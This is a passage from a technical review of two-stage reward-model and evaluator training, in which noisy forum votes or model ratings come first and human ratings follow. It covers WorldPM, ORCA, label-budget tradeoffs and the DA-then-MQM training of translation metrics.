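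In one pair from the chatbot users' test, the question is whether $a+c$ must divide $b+d$ whenever $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$. It does not have to, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. One answer gives this counterexample and the other gives a false proof. *WorldPM* scored the counterexample at 0.76 and the false proof at −1.84, which the test counts as a mistake because the user chose the false proof.

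To see how much of the problem was due to style, Wang and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts each judge's choice from the model's scores and the answers' length and formatting. This style control hardly changed the results for the trained annotators but changed them considerably for chatbot users and GPT-4. The effect grew during training because the model's scores depended less and less on style, while the test labels still favored it. Style explains only part of the problem, since more forum data brought no improvement on subjective tests even with the control. The team did not determine why.

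The same conflict appeared when the reward models chose the best of 256 answers to each prompt. The chosen answers became shorter as training progressed. On Alpaca Eval, whose judge is asked to pick the best output from a human perspective, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 600,000 pairs. On Arena Hard, whose instructions ask for concise answers, results kept improving until about 10 million pairs.

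### A length bias that shrinks during the noisy stage

Longer answers on StackExchange tend to get slightly more votes, which is reasonable because they often took more work. Very early in training, the model exaggerated this tendency. It was right on 82% of held-out pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. A model that judged by length alone would have scored 100% and 0%, so this one already used other information, but it relied heavily on length.

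As training continued, accuracy on the first group stayed about the same. On the pairs won by the shorter answer, it rose by a similar amount with each doubling of the number of training pairs. The model had first learned a shortcut that works for most pairs, and the remaining errors then led it to learn features that work for both groups.

This shows that a model can partly unlearn a bias without any clean labels. However, the only correction came from votes that contradicted the length shortcut, and the votes as a whole still favour length. The correlation between the model's choices and length fell during training but stayed above the correlation between votes and length. The model was therefore exaggerating the votes' bias less. Training on more votes of the same kind should not reduce the bias below the level in the votes, so removing the rest requires labels from another source.

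Training on the comparison loss alone may have transferred badly for Askell and colleagues because their model relied on length. Reliance on length also grew in Wu's reward models under random noise. Askell and colleagues tested the losses on 1.1 million Reddit pairs, which may have been too few for the model to stop relying on such shortcuts. *WorldPM* describes no word-prediction loss, yet its models transfer well.

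### Fine-tuning with and without the forum stage

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets, starting from either the forum-trained model or the original language model. HelpSteer2 has about 7,000 pairs, UltraFeedback about 100,000 and RLHFlow about 800,000. The table gives style-controlled accuracy in percent, first without the forum stage and then with it. The means cover all 18 accuracy tests in the paper.

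| Test | Model | HelpSteer2 (7K) | UltraFeedback (100K) | RLHFlow (800K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias (adversarial) | 7B | 78.9 → 86.6 | 81.7 → 82.9 | 83.4 → 85.7 |
| OffsetBias (adversarial) | 72B | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| RM-Bench mathematics (objective) | 7B | 70.7 → 76.0 | 72.1 → 75.7 | 76.6 → 80.4 |
| RM-Bench mathematics (objective) | 72B | 72.8 → 77.7 | 73.7 → 77.8 | 87.8 → 86.2 |
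| Chatbot users' choices (subjective) | 7B | 63.3 → 64.9 | 63.2 → 63.9 | 66.2 → 66.8 |
| Chatbot users' choices (subjective) | 72B | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| RewardBench safety | 7B | 90.7 → 94.5 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 90.9 → 92.0 |
| RewardBench safety | 72B | 92.0 → 93.5 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 92.1 → 92.0 |
| Mean of 18 tests | 7B | 75.8 → 78.5 | 76.7 → 77.8 | 78.6 → 79.9 |
| Mean of 18 tests | 72B | 78.0 → 81.3 | 79.6 → 81.0 | 82.0 → 82.3 |

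The forum stage helped most when the fine-tuning set was small. With HelpSteer2, the mean score rose by 2.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.3 for the 72-billion-parameter model. With RLHFlow, the larger model gained only 0.3 points and did worse on 7 of the 18 tests. A developer who already has 800,000 good pairs and a large model would therefore gain little from the extra stage.

Training on 15 million free forum votes and then 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs came close to training on 800,000 RLHFlow pairs without the forum stage, a useful result for anyone short of labels. The 7-billion model averaged 78.5% with the forum stage and HelpSteer2, and 78.6% with RLHFlow alone. The 72-billion model averaged 81.3% and 82.0%. The differences were large on some individual tests, with RLHFlow well ahead on some mathematics tests and well behind on one test of harmlessness.

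Much of the benefit seems to come from relying less on style. Without style control, the forum stage raises the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on OffsetBias after HelpSteer2 from 63.8% to 82.4%, a gain of 18.6 points. With style control, the gain is 7.7 points. The control discounts length and formatting for both models, so it hides the forum stage's advantage in resisting them. A reward model's scores don't include this correction unless someone builds it in, so the larger gain may be closer to what a user would notice.

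Fine-tuning also lowered scores on the chat part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model notices planted factual errors. Before fine-tuning, the forum-trained model scored around 90% on both this part and OffsetBias. Afterwards, the 72-billion-parameter model scored between 79% and 85% on the chat part, depending on the dataset.

The team also tested how much forum data was needed by fine-tuning the 72-billion-parameter model from versions saved after 5, 10 and 15 million pairs. Five million pairs already gave a substantial gain. With more pairs, results improved most consistently on the objective tests and fluctuated on the subjective ones. Training loss dropped suddenly at about 12.6 million pairs, which Wang and colleagues interpret as the model discovering a more general representation of preferences, but much of the benefit had appeared well before then.

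Finally, they used two 72-billion-parameter reward models, one with the forum stage and one without, to train the language model QwQ-32B by reinforcement learning. The forum stage improved the policy on all eight benchmarks. It raised the score from 56.6 to 64.5 on an in-house coding test and from 91.1 to 93.1 on Arena Hard, but only from 90.9 to 91.0 on Alpaca Eval. This is stronger evidence than the table because it tests the reward models in use, but it comes from one pair of reward models trained on in-house preference data.

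### Votes, extra text and the quality of the target set

These comparisons show that the forum stage usually helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the votes, because the forum-trained model has also processed about 30 billion more tokens of questions and answers than its baseline, using far more computation. Askell and colleagues' control suggests that extra text alone does little, and the models trained on discarded pairs show that the direction of the votes strongly affects what a model learns. *WorldPM* has no equivalent control for its fine-tuning results. Training on the same 15 million pairs with randomly chosen winners would provide a useful one.

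Not all of the fine-tuning data are clean. UltraFeedback consists of model ratings of doubtful accuracy, so moving to it from StackExchange replaces one imperfect source with another. HelpSteer2 was labelled by trained annotators under quality control, which makes it the closest of the three to a clean stage, and it shows the largest gains. But it is also by far the smallest set, so the larger gains could come from better labels, fewer labels, or both.

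A smaller uncertainty is the form of the labels. Wang and colleagues say they follow the binary approach of Askell and colleagues, but they describe training on direct comparisons between two different answers, which Askell and colleagues call ranked. *WorldPM* therefore doesn't test whether good/bad labels would still be better with 15 million pairs.

### Successors that replace the votes

Several later projects also train on large sets of easily collected comparisons, but replace forum votes with other sources. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) pretrains reward models to tell different policies apart, and uses the version of *WorldPM* fine-tuned on UltraFeedback as one of its baselines. *WildReward* (2026) trains on the feedback users give in conversations with chatbots. It uses no annotated pairs and reports results comparable to or better than those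 of conventional reward models.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) use no human judgements in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*. They cut passages of mathematical web text in two and train a reward model to prefer the real continuation of each passage to continuations of other passages. Training on only 11 million tokens raised the average score on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points over the untrained reward model, taking the best point in each run. The gain was 0.8 points when they cut only between sentences. In that version, the wrong continuations mostly came from unrelated passages and were too easy to reject.

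Votes probably still add something. Fan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.8% on the original RewardBench, while the model of the same size trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs scored 84.4%. The comparison is unfair because the StackExchange pairs contain roughly 150 times as much text.

Comparisons made without judges can also produce a poor reward model. Askell and colleagues replaced the worse Reddit comment in each pair with one written by a model, and found better transfer to two target tasks that contained model-written text. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, similarly trained a reward model to prefer human image captions to a model's captions of the same images. It scored 36% on a preference benchmark, worse than guessing. Human and model captions differ in length and style as well as accuracy, and the reward model learned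 all of these differences. They got much better results when they made the worse caption by changing a single fact in the human one, such as the colour of a fence, so that the two differed in little else.

Votes have a related weakness, because they compare answers written by people, while an evaluator usually judges answers written by models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses Reddit votes on human-written stories to train a large judge, which then supplies the labels for smaller ones. The paper warns that agreement with these votes does not show that the judge's preferences are reliable on text a policy generates later.

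## A judge trained on model ratings and then human ratings

*WorldPM* compared reward models with and without a noisy stage, but the data used after the forum votes were only partly clean. Sedláček, Barahona and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct test in *ORCA*. They trained a small evaluator, also called ORCA, first on ratings by language models and then on ratings by people, and tested every partial version of this schedule, including the clean-only baseline, on a benchmark kept out of training. They devised the schedule after the paper's reviewers asked for stricter tests outside the training domain.

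ORCA scores free-form answers to questions about audio recordings using only text. Its input is the question, a reference answer, the answer to be scored, and a rationale, which is a short description of the recording that explains why the reference is right. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the rationales from the audio. In one example, the question is which instruments feature in a recording, the reference answer is trumpets, trombones and tubas, and the answer to be scored is only trumpets and trombones. Five people rated this answer 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 on a scale from 1 (not correct) to 5 (completely correct).

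The version used to compare schedules outputs a probability $\phi_k$ for each rating $k$ from 1 to 5. If people gave an answer the ratings $y_1, \dots, y_N$, its loss is

$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ln \phi_{y_j}.$$

For the instruments answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives probability 0.6 to a rating of 3 and 0.4 to a rating of 4. The mean of this distribution, 3.4, is the predicted score, and the spread predicts how much people will disagree.

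### Three sets of ratings

For stage 1, the team took questions about speech, sound and music from the training data of Audio Flamingo 3, an audio model. Five language models with 4 to 14 billion parameters wrote correct, partly correct and incorrect answers and then rated them. This produced 5 million examples, none with a rationale.

Stage 2 uses 2,000 questions, with rationales, from two benchmarks, MMAU and MMAR. Fifteen audio models answered every question. Each of the five language models then rewrote every answer in three ways: one kept its meaning, one introduced a single mistake, and one contradicted the reference. The same five models rated all of the roughly 480,000 original and rewritten answers.

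For stage 3, 37 volunteers at a speech-technology workshop and the researchers rated the answers, giving each one 2.7 ratings on average. They also flagged faulty questions, references and rationales. The team corrected many of these and discarded about a third of the ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.59 for the discarded ratings and 0.82 for the rest. Each run used about 1,960 of the remaining 2,459 rated answers for training and the others for validation and testing.

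| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Five language models | The same five models | People |
| Training examples | 5 million | About 414,000 | About 1,960 |
| Rationales | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum steps | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Peak learning rate | $5\times10^{-5}$ | $2\times10^{-5}$ | $2\times10^{-5}$ |
| Most examples processed | 160,000 | 80,000 | 32,000 |

The last row follows from the batch size of 16. The model trained on at most about 3% of the stage 1 data and 20% of the stage 2 data, but it could go through the human ratings 16 times. In each stage, the learning rate rises to a peak and then falls steadily to a tenth of that peak. Training stops early if validation performance doesn't improve for five checks in a row.

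Stage 2 contains paraphrased answers to the same questions that people rated, so it could easily have leaked test data. For each run, the team removed every stage 2 example whose question appeared in that run's test set, which reduced 480,000 examples to about 414,000. In a separate experiment on unfamiliar audio models, they removed the held-out models' answers and all paraphrases of those answers, leaving about 410,000 examples.

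The comparison of schedules uses a third benchmark, MMAU-Pro, which supplies no data to any training stage. People rated 1,240 answers to 248 of its questions. The questions are new to ORCA, but the answers come from eight of the same fifteen audio models, so their style is familiar.

### Results for every partial schedule

The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model five times on each schedule, with a different split of the human data each time. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation with the average human rating, multiplied by 100, and the mean absolute error. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the five runs.

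| Stages | Correlation | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.26 ± 0.00 | 22.50 ± 0.00 |
| 2 | 80.65 ± 0.86 | 10.46 ± 0.71 |
| 1, then 2 | 80.15 ± 0.83 | 10.60 ± 0.67 |
| 3 (human ratings only) | 82.96 ± 0.83 | 8.72 ± 0.30 |
| 1, then 3 | 83.55 ± 0.72 | 8.32 ± 0.21 |
| 2, then 3 | 84.32 ± 1.19 | 7.89 ± 0.41 |
| 1, then 2, then 3 | 84.51 ± 0.60 | 7.79 ± 0.34 |

Training on fewer than 2,000 human-rated answers produced a better evaluator than training on any amount of model-rated data. Adding both noisy stages raised the correlation by another 1.55 points and cut the error by about a tenth. Nearly all of this improvement came from stage 2. Stage 1 did not help when followed by stage 2 alone, and it appeared to help only when human ratings followed.

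The model ratings are fairly good. Four of the five raters have published correlations on MMAU-Pro, ranging from 70.2 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 82.1 for the 12-billion-parameter version. Stage 2 alone brought ORCA to 80.65, above three of these four, probably because training on five raters averages out some of their individual errors.

All five models may share an error that comes from their instructions, which defined a 5 as a full match in meaning and detail and did not mention length. The human raters had to consider length. Their instructions required a short and precise answer for a 5, and a correct but wordy answer could lose a point. The models' ratings therefore probably contain systematic noise on long answers, which only the human stage could correct.

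Stage 1 shows that a poor evaluator can still be a usable starting point. The stage 1 model had an error of 22.5%, more than twice that of stage 2, perhaps partly because it had no rationales to learn from. But after training on the human ratings, its error fell to 8.32%, slightly below that of the model trained on human ratings alone.

The noisy stages raised ORCA's score from below to above that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025 that scored 83.89 as a judge on the same test. But some other design choices had at least as large an effect. Replacing the five rating probabilities with a smooth Beta distribution lowered the fully trained model's score to 82.78, which cancels the whole gain from the noisy stages.

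### How certain the gain is

If the five runs were independent, the gain from both noisy stages, measured in standard errors, would be

$$\frac{84.51 - 82.96}{\sqrt{(0.60^2 + 0.83^2)/5}} = \frac{1.55}{0.46} \approx 3.4.$$

Two standard errors is a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. By the same calculation, the difference is 2.1 standard errors when only stage 2 is added to the human ratings and 1.2 when only stage 1 is added. Putting stage 1 before stages 2 and 3 adds 0.19 points, or 0.3 standard errors, which is well within noise. A difference that small would need nearly 200 independent runs of each schedule to reach two standard errors.

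But the runs are not independent. Each trains on 80% of the same human data, so any two share at least roughly three quarters of their training answers. All five use the same 1,240 test answers, which come in groups of about five per question. The zero spread for stage 1 also suggests that every run started from the same stage 1 model. If so, the experiment does not measure how much a different stage 1 run would have changed the result. All of this makes the standard errors too small. Comparing the schedules on each split could reduce the standard errors, since the schedules probably do well or badly on the same splits, but the paper gives only averages and standard deviations. The noisy stages probably did help, but the size of the improvement is much less certain than 3.4 standard errors implies.

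It is also unclear what caused the improvement. The full schedule allows up to 17,000 training steps, while the human-only model gets up to 2,000. Both use the same peak learning rate on the human data, although a model already trained to rate answers may need a different rate from one with an untrained output layer. Stage 2 also adds questions that the human training set lacks, and it has about 240 answers per question, compared with fewer than two in the human set. Some of the gain may come from training on these questions, rationales and answers, regardless of their ratings.

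### What a fair comparison needs

A few more runs could separate these explanations.

| Run to compare with the full schedule | What the difference measures | Done for ORCA? |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings only, with equal compute and tuning | Benefit of the noisy stages | Yes, but with fewer steps and the same learning rate |
| Noisy stages with their ratings shuffled | Benefit of the ratings over the extra text | No |
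| All the data in one shuffled mixture | Benefit of training in stages | No |
| Human ratings first, model ratings last | Benefit of ending on clean data | No |
| The main runs again with smaller human sets | How the benefit depends on the number of clean labels | No |

A stronger equal-compute baseline would use the extra compute to try different learning rates and stopping points, or to average several human-only models, rather than to train one human-only model for longer. At 17,000 steps, that model would go through its 1,960 answers about 139 times and would probably memorise them.

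A fair mixture would keep the same proportion of human-rated examples as the full schedule, so that only the order changed. In the full schedule, up to 32,000 of the 272,000 examples processed have a human rating. That is about 12%, or roughly two answers in each batch of 16. If the team pooled all the data and drew examples at random, fewer than one in 2,500 would have a human rating.

A noisy stage can help a great deal with 100 clean labels and not at all with 10,000, so a study needs to test several clean-set sizes to find where the benefit disappears. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023), the source of the eight-task experiments in Zhu's thesis, compared noisy-then-clean training with training on clean labels alone. With 50 clean examples per class (or 500 sentences, for tasks that tag words), the noisy stage added less than 1% on six of the eight tasks.

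The test labels must also be clean and come from a different source than the noisy ones, so an evaluator gets no credit for repeating the noisy raters' mistakes. The MMAU-Pro ratings come from people and agree well, with an alpha of 0.83. However, the team left out 136 of the 384 sampled questions because annotators flagged or skipped them. The test therefore doesn't show how the schedules compare on unclear questions, where model and human ratings may differ most.

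Clean validation labels should count as part of the clean data because, as Zhu and colleagues found, they are often more useful for training than for validation. ORCA uses about 245 human-rated answers to decide when to stop training. Both the full schedule and the human-only baseline have access to them, so the comparison is even, but a developer copying the method would need to pay for them.

### Other evaluators trained in two stages

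Two-stage training does not always move from worse labels to better ones. In *PoQ-Judge*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained three small evaluators for a network of independent computers that run language models and are paid according to the quality of their answers. The largest evaluator, DeBERTa with 184 million parameters, was trained first on 45,000 UltraFeedback examples scored by GPT-4, at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, and then on 1,400 answers and summaries scored by GPT-4o-mini, at a quarter of that rate.

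Both sets of labels come from models, and nothing suggests that GPT-4o-mini, the smaller of the two, rates more accurately. The main change is the subject matter, which moves from general instructions to the question answering and summarisation the network is meant for. The paper justifies the first stage on the grounds that 1,400 examples are too few to train an encoder from random weights, but DeBERTa is already pretrained. The paper doesn't report a run trained on the 1,400 examples alone, which would have shown whether UltraFeedback helped.

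The test is also flawed because the team compared the evaluator's scores with the word overlap between each answer and a reference, not with human ratings. The correlation was 0.83 for question answering, where correct answers are short phrases, and only 0.20 for summaries, where a good summary can use quite different words from the reference. Tian and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the overlap measure.

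Studies of speech-quality evaluators, which predict the average score listeners would give a recording, come closer to a proper baseline. *JSQA* (2025) pretrains on pairs of recordings chosen around the smallest difference people can hear, then fine-tunes on listeners' scores. It reports far better results than training on the scores from scratch. That baseline uses only clean labels, but the first stage teaches a related skill rather than a noisy version of the same ratings. *SA-SSL-MOS* (2026) trains on one set of listener scores for 30 passes and on the target set for 3, and compares this with 30 passes on the target set alone, using ten runs of each. The baseline gets ten times as many passes over the target data, which answers the objection that it had too little training. Both sets contain human scores, though, so the design tests a change of domain more than a change in label quality.

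Research on factual-consistency checkers, which decide whether a document supports a claim, offers a way to separate the effect of labels from the effect of text. *TrueTeacher* (2023) tests whether its synthetic training data works better than an older dataset because of its summaries or its labels. Relabeling the older dataset's summaries with a large language model improved results by 5.6%. A second experiment kept the synthetic dataset's summaries and flipped enough labels to match the older dataset's accuracy. Applying both steps to ORCA's stage 2 would show how much of its benefit comes from the ratings.

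The gap between noisy and clean labels can be small for these checkers. *MiniCheck* (2024) compared 80 of its automatically labelled examples with a consensus of three annotators. The automatic labels were right 78–80% of the time, and a single annotator was right 85–88% of the time. There were only 40 examples of each of two types, so differences of 5 to 10 points are uncertain. A clean stage labelled by one person per example might therefore be only slightly cleaner than the noisy stage before it. *WeCheck* (2022), another checker, reverses the order, starting with data from a closely related task and finishing on weak labels.

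A clean-only baseline can also mislead if its clean data come from a different source than the test data. *DMDD* (2023) trained a model to find mentions of datasets in scientific papers. Training on weak labels and then on 100 human-labelled sequences gave better results than training on 4,900 human-labelled sequences alone. But the 100 sequences came from the same collection as the test set, and the 4,900 came from a different one. The 98% reduction in human-labelled sequences may therefore be due as much to matching the test data as to the weak labels.

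### What a label budget buys

Whether a noisy stage is worth paying for depends on the price of each kind of label and on the total budget. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) priced clean labels at \$1 each and noisy labels, which came from a model with half a billion parameters, at \$0.10. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on noisy labels and then on clean ones, using yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks. For each budget, which included the cost of validation labels, they looked for the mix of noisy and clean labels that gave the highest accuracy.

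For a budget of \$257, the best mix was about 90% noisy labels. An average label then costs $0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.19$ dollars, so the budget buys about 1,350 labels, roughly 1,215 noisy and 135 clean. About half the money goes to each kind. The table gives the approximate purchases for five budgets, with accuracy averaged over three tasks.

| Budget | Noisy labels | Clean labels | Accuracy |
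|---|---|---|---|
| \$17 | 170 | 0 | 60% |
| \$65 | 650 | 0 | 70% |
| \$257 | 1,215 | 135 | 77% |
| \$1,025 | 420 | 980 | 82% |
| \$4,097 | 0 | 4,097 | 87% |

A very small budget buys too few clean labels to teach the task, so it is best spent entirely on noisy ones. With a medium budget, training on noisy labels brings the model close to the best performance those labels can produce, and training on clean labels then improves it further. When the budget is large enough for thousands of clean labels, the noisy stage is no longer worth paying for.

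Random noise alone would not produce this pattern. At the earlier rate, about 2.8 noisy labels are worth one clean label (for 20% random errors on near-even pairs), so ten noisy labels for the price of one clean label would be the better purchase at any budget. The small model's errors are presumably systematic. *When is a better LLM worth paying for?* (2026) makes the same distinction in a theoretical model of labelling, in which a cheap language model makes systematic errors on certain classes and an expert-reviewed source costs more.

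The \$0.10 price is also artificial, because the small model that supplied the noisy labels had been trained on 8,000 correct labels. At the stated price of \$1 each, those would cost \$8,000, almost twice the largest budget in the table. The example therefore applies best when a suitable labelling model already exists.

ORCA's raters were ready-made, so its noisy labels would have been much cheaper than its human ones. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a study of training data at fixed budgets, gets 10,000 human-annotated examples for \$13,000, or \$1.30 each. Suppose a human rating costs this much and a model rating costs \$0.001, the price given earlier for labelling a short comment. ORCA's human training set of about 5,200 ratings would then cost \$6,800. Stage 2 processes at most 80,000 answers with five model ratings each, and those ratings would cost at most \$400.

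The same \$400 would buy about 310 human ratings, enough for 115 more answers, or 6% more human data. That seems very unlikely to raise the correlation by the 1.36 points that stage 2 added. Having a model rate all 414,000 answers would cost about \$2,070, the price of 30% more human data. These figures exclude computing and the cost of writing the rationales and paraphrases, but the team trained a 1-billion-parameter version through all three stages in about five hours on one graphics card. At these prices, a noisy stage is worth trying even if its benefit is uncertain.

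Other options fall between the two kinds of label. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) analyses how to divide a fixed budget between exact labels and cheaper comparisons, in which a person says which of two model-generated labels is closer to the truth. For ORCA, an annotator could choose between two models' ratings of an answer instead of rating it from scratch.

The best split also depends on the evaluator's size. In Mallen and Belrose's experiments on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, 256 to 1,024 clean examples brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter Llama model knew, but did not reliably do so for the 8-billion one. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% after fine-tuning on about ten clean examples. A large model that already knows the answers needs labels mainly to learn what the task is, and a few clean ones are enough. Judging answers may require more clean labels, because a rating scale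 has conventions, such as how much to deduct for a missing instrument or a wordy reply, that a model cannot work out from knowing the right answer.

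## Switching label sources: mixing, learning rates and forgetting

ORCA switched entirely from model ratings to human ratings in a single step. Developers can instead keep some noisy labels to the end. They also have to decide how far to cut the learning rate and which version of the model to carry over. The best evidence on these choices comes from machine translation metrics, where training on DA ratings and then on MQM ratings is standard. BLEURT (2020), an early example of two-stage training, learned to predict automatic similarity scores for synthetic sentence pairs before learning from human ratings.

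### Many rough ratings, few careful ones

Most of these ratings come from WMT, an annual conference that runs competitions for translation systems. DA ratings are quick to give, so WMT could cover nearly 50 language pairs. But raters use the scale differently, and some years' ratings are poor. For *MetricX-24*, the Google team left out the 2021 ratings of translations into English because they made the metric worse. The team also dropped nearly all of those from 2022, because quality on the crowd-work site MTurk had been declining.

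MQM ratings take far more time and money to collect. WMT has collected them only since 2020, and MetricX-24 had them for just four language pairs: English–German, English–Russian, and English–Chinese in both directions. The ratings are more consistent because a small group of annotators follows a shared rubric. Even so, leaving out the 2020 MQM ratings consistently improved the metric.

### Forgetting during the MQM stage

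The MetricX-24 team first trains its 13-billion-parameter model on DA ratings for 16,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. It then trains the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) for another 8,000 steps at 0.0002, mainly on MQM ratings. At 256 examples per step, the first stage processes about 4.1 million examples and the second about 2 million.

MetricX-23, the previous version, used only MQM ratings and a few synthetic examples in its second stage. To see how such a stage affects performance on other languages, the team tested models on DA ratings from 2023. Segment accuracy is the share of pairs of translations of the same text that the metric and the raters rank the same way. System accuracy is the equivalent share for pairs of translation systems, ranked by their average scores. Each table cell gives segment accuracy, then system accuracy, in percent.

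| Language pair | In the MQM training data? | DA only | DA, then MQM | DA, then MQM with some DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | No | 59.54 / 87.62 | 57.43 / 82.86 | 60.16 / 86.67 |
| German–English | No | 61.14 / 92.31 | 61.65 / 85.90 | 62.29 / 88.46 |
| English–German | Yes | 61.77 / 95.45 | 61.59 / 93.94 | 61.88 / 95.45 |
| Chinese–English | Yes | 56.33 / 79.05 | 55.99 / 81.90 | 56.67 / 80.95 |

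After training on MQM ratings alone, the metric got worse at judging Czech, in both system and segment accuracy. For German–English, system accuracy fell by 6.4 points while segment accuracy rose slightly. System accuracy rests on few comparisons, though. The Czech figures correspond to a drop from 92 to 87 correct pairs of systems out of 105, and the German–English fall is also five pairs, out of 78. The team ran each setting with only one random seed.

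A metric may agree less with DA ratings because it has adopted the stricter standard of MQM, not because it has become worse. The team saw this with Chinese–English, where training on MQM ratings gave worse results than training on DA ratings when tested against DA ratings, but not against MQM ratings. But a change of standard should affect every language pair, and segment accuracy barely changed for the two pairs with MQM data. Forgetting is the more likely explanation for Czech. All languages share the same weights, and when every example comes from the same four language pairs, the loss doesn't penalise updates that worsen the scores for a fifth pair.

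The team addressed this with replay, keeping some of the earlier data in the later stage. They mixed in one DA rating for every four MQM ratings, or about 51 of the 256 examples in each step. This raised Czech segment accuracy slightly above its level after the DA stage and recovered four of the five lost pairs of systems. Agreement with MQM ratings changed by amounts the team considered normal variation between runs. After submitting the metric to the WMT competition, they experimented further and chose a ratio of 1:10, or about 23 examples per step.

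Replay also helped the metric detect gross errors. The team tested a version that works with or without a reference translation, comparing its scores for intact translations and the same translations with some text removed. It preferred the intact translation in 69% of pairs when trained without replay and 82% when trained with it. When the bad translation was instead a fluent translation of a different sentence, replay raised accuracy from 81% to 92%. The MQM ratings probably include few translations this bad, so training only on them does little to preserve the model's ability to recognise such errors.

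### Putting the ratings on one scale

High scores are good on the DA scale and bad on the MQM scale, which stops at 25 instead of 100. To correct for differences between DA raters, developers usually convert each rater's scores to z-scores:

$$z = \frac{s - \mu_r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of rater $r$'s scores. A score of 70 becomes −1 if the rater averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and +1 if the rater averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20.

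For its DA stage, *MetricX-24* flips the sign of the z-scores, so that lower is better, and clips them to between −1 and 1. The MQM stage uses the raw scale of 0 to 25. Right after the switch, the metric outputs at most about 1 for a translation with an MQM score of 6, which gives a squared error of about 25. Much of the early training in the second stage probably goes into stretching the output range rather than learning about translation errors.

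Replayed DA ratings have to match the new scale. The team tried several combinations and got the best results by converting raw DA scores linearly with $(100 - s)/4$, so 100 becomes 0 and 80 becomes 5. The conversion aligns the ends of the two scales, but translations that get an 80 from a crowd worker may still differ in quality from those that get a 5 from a professional. Using raw scores also loses the correction for individual raters.

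*XCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) avoids the jump by using a scale from 0 to 1 throughout. Since z-scores have no fixed minimum or maximum, it defines 0 as the average z-score of translations that every rater scored 0, and 1 as the average z-score of translations that every rater scored 100. For MQM, it subtracts the error total from 25 and divides the result by 25, so a total of 6 becomes 0.76.

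A third solution is to predict differences. *PEAR* (2026) introduces a metric that takes two translations of the same text and predicts how much better one is than the other. It is trained on the unnormalised difference between their human scores. The model multiplies its output by a scalar $\alpha$, which is fixed during the DA stage and trainable during the MQM stage. This lets the model adapt to the MQM scale largely by changing one parameter.

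### Hard switches, mixtures and source tags

PEAR trains first on 7 million pairs with DA ratings in 51 language pairs, and then only on 6 million pairs with MQM ratings in 10 language pairs. Its main test covers three language pairs with MQM ratings, so it doesn't show whether the metric became worse at the other languages. The comparison models in the paper go through the same two stages, so they don't show what the DA stage contributes.

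In one variant, *PEAR* mixes noisy labels with the professional ratings in the final stage. The noisy labels come from GPT-4.1-mini, which marked errors in 2 million more pairs, adding six language pairs. Average agreement with the test ratings rose from 69.4 to 70.0 for the 560-million-parameter model and from 69.8 to 70.1 for the 3.5-billion-parameter one. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings imitate the MQM procedure, so they conflict less with the professional ratings than DA scores would.

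XCOMET has three phases because it learns two tasks, scoring a translation and marking the words that are wrong. Guerreiro and colleagues combine the two losses as

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{score}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{words}}.$$

The first phase uses about a million DA ratings in 36 language pairs and trains only the scoring. The second uses 176,000 MQM examples in 14 language pairs, with $\lambda = 0.983$ putting nearly all the weight on marking words. The last phase uses about 25,000 high-quality MQM examples, each annotated by three people, plus some synthetic errors, and lowers $\lambda$ to 0.055 to move most of the weight back to scoring.

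Guerreiro and colleagues describe this phase as a way to repair any decline in scoring during the second phase. It therefore addresses forgetting as well as label quality, and the paper does not test the phases separately. To limit how much each phase disturbs the model, they also freeze its main network for the first 30% of a pass through the data while the output layers adapt.

The final 25,000 examples come from a study in which professionals rated translation systems from WMT 2020. The MetricX-24 team left out that year's MQM ratings. The two teams used different models and test sets, so both choices may have been right, but it isn't obvious which professional ratings belong in the last stage.

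Mixing DA and MQM ratings creates a conflict when the two groups of raters would score the same translation differently. Suppose professional MQM raters give a translation 6, while DA raters miss its major error and give it the equivalent of 2. A model that minimises squared error without knowing the source of each rating learns the weighted average of the two scores. With one DA rating for every four MQM ratings, this is $(2 + 4\times 6)/5 = 5.2$. At 1:10 it is 5.6, and with equal numbers it is 4. Replaying more DA ratings protects other languages better but pulls the scores further towards these noisy ratings.

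Juraska and colleagues avoid this compromise in MetricX-25 by adding a line to the input that gives the score type, "MQM" or "ESA". The same model can then learn to output 6 for one type and 2 for the other. For an ESA (error span annotation) rating, an expert marks the errors and then gives a score from 0 to 100. The team labels DA ratings as ESA because the two have the same scale and similar distributions. With these tags, the second stage uses equal amounts of DA and MQM data. Users request the MQM type to get a professional-style score.

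### Whether the DA stage helps

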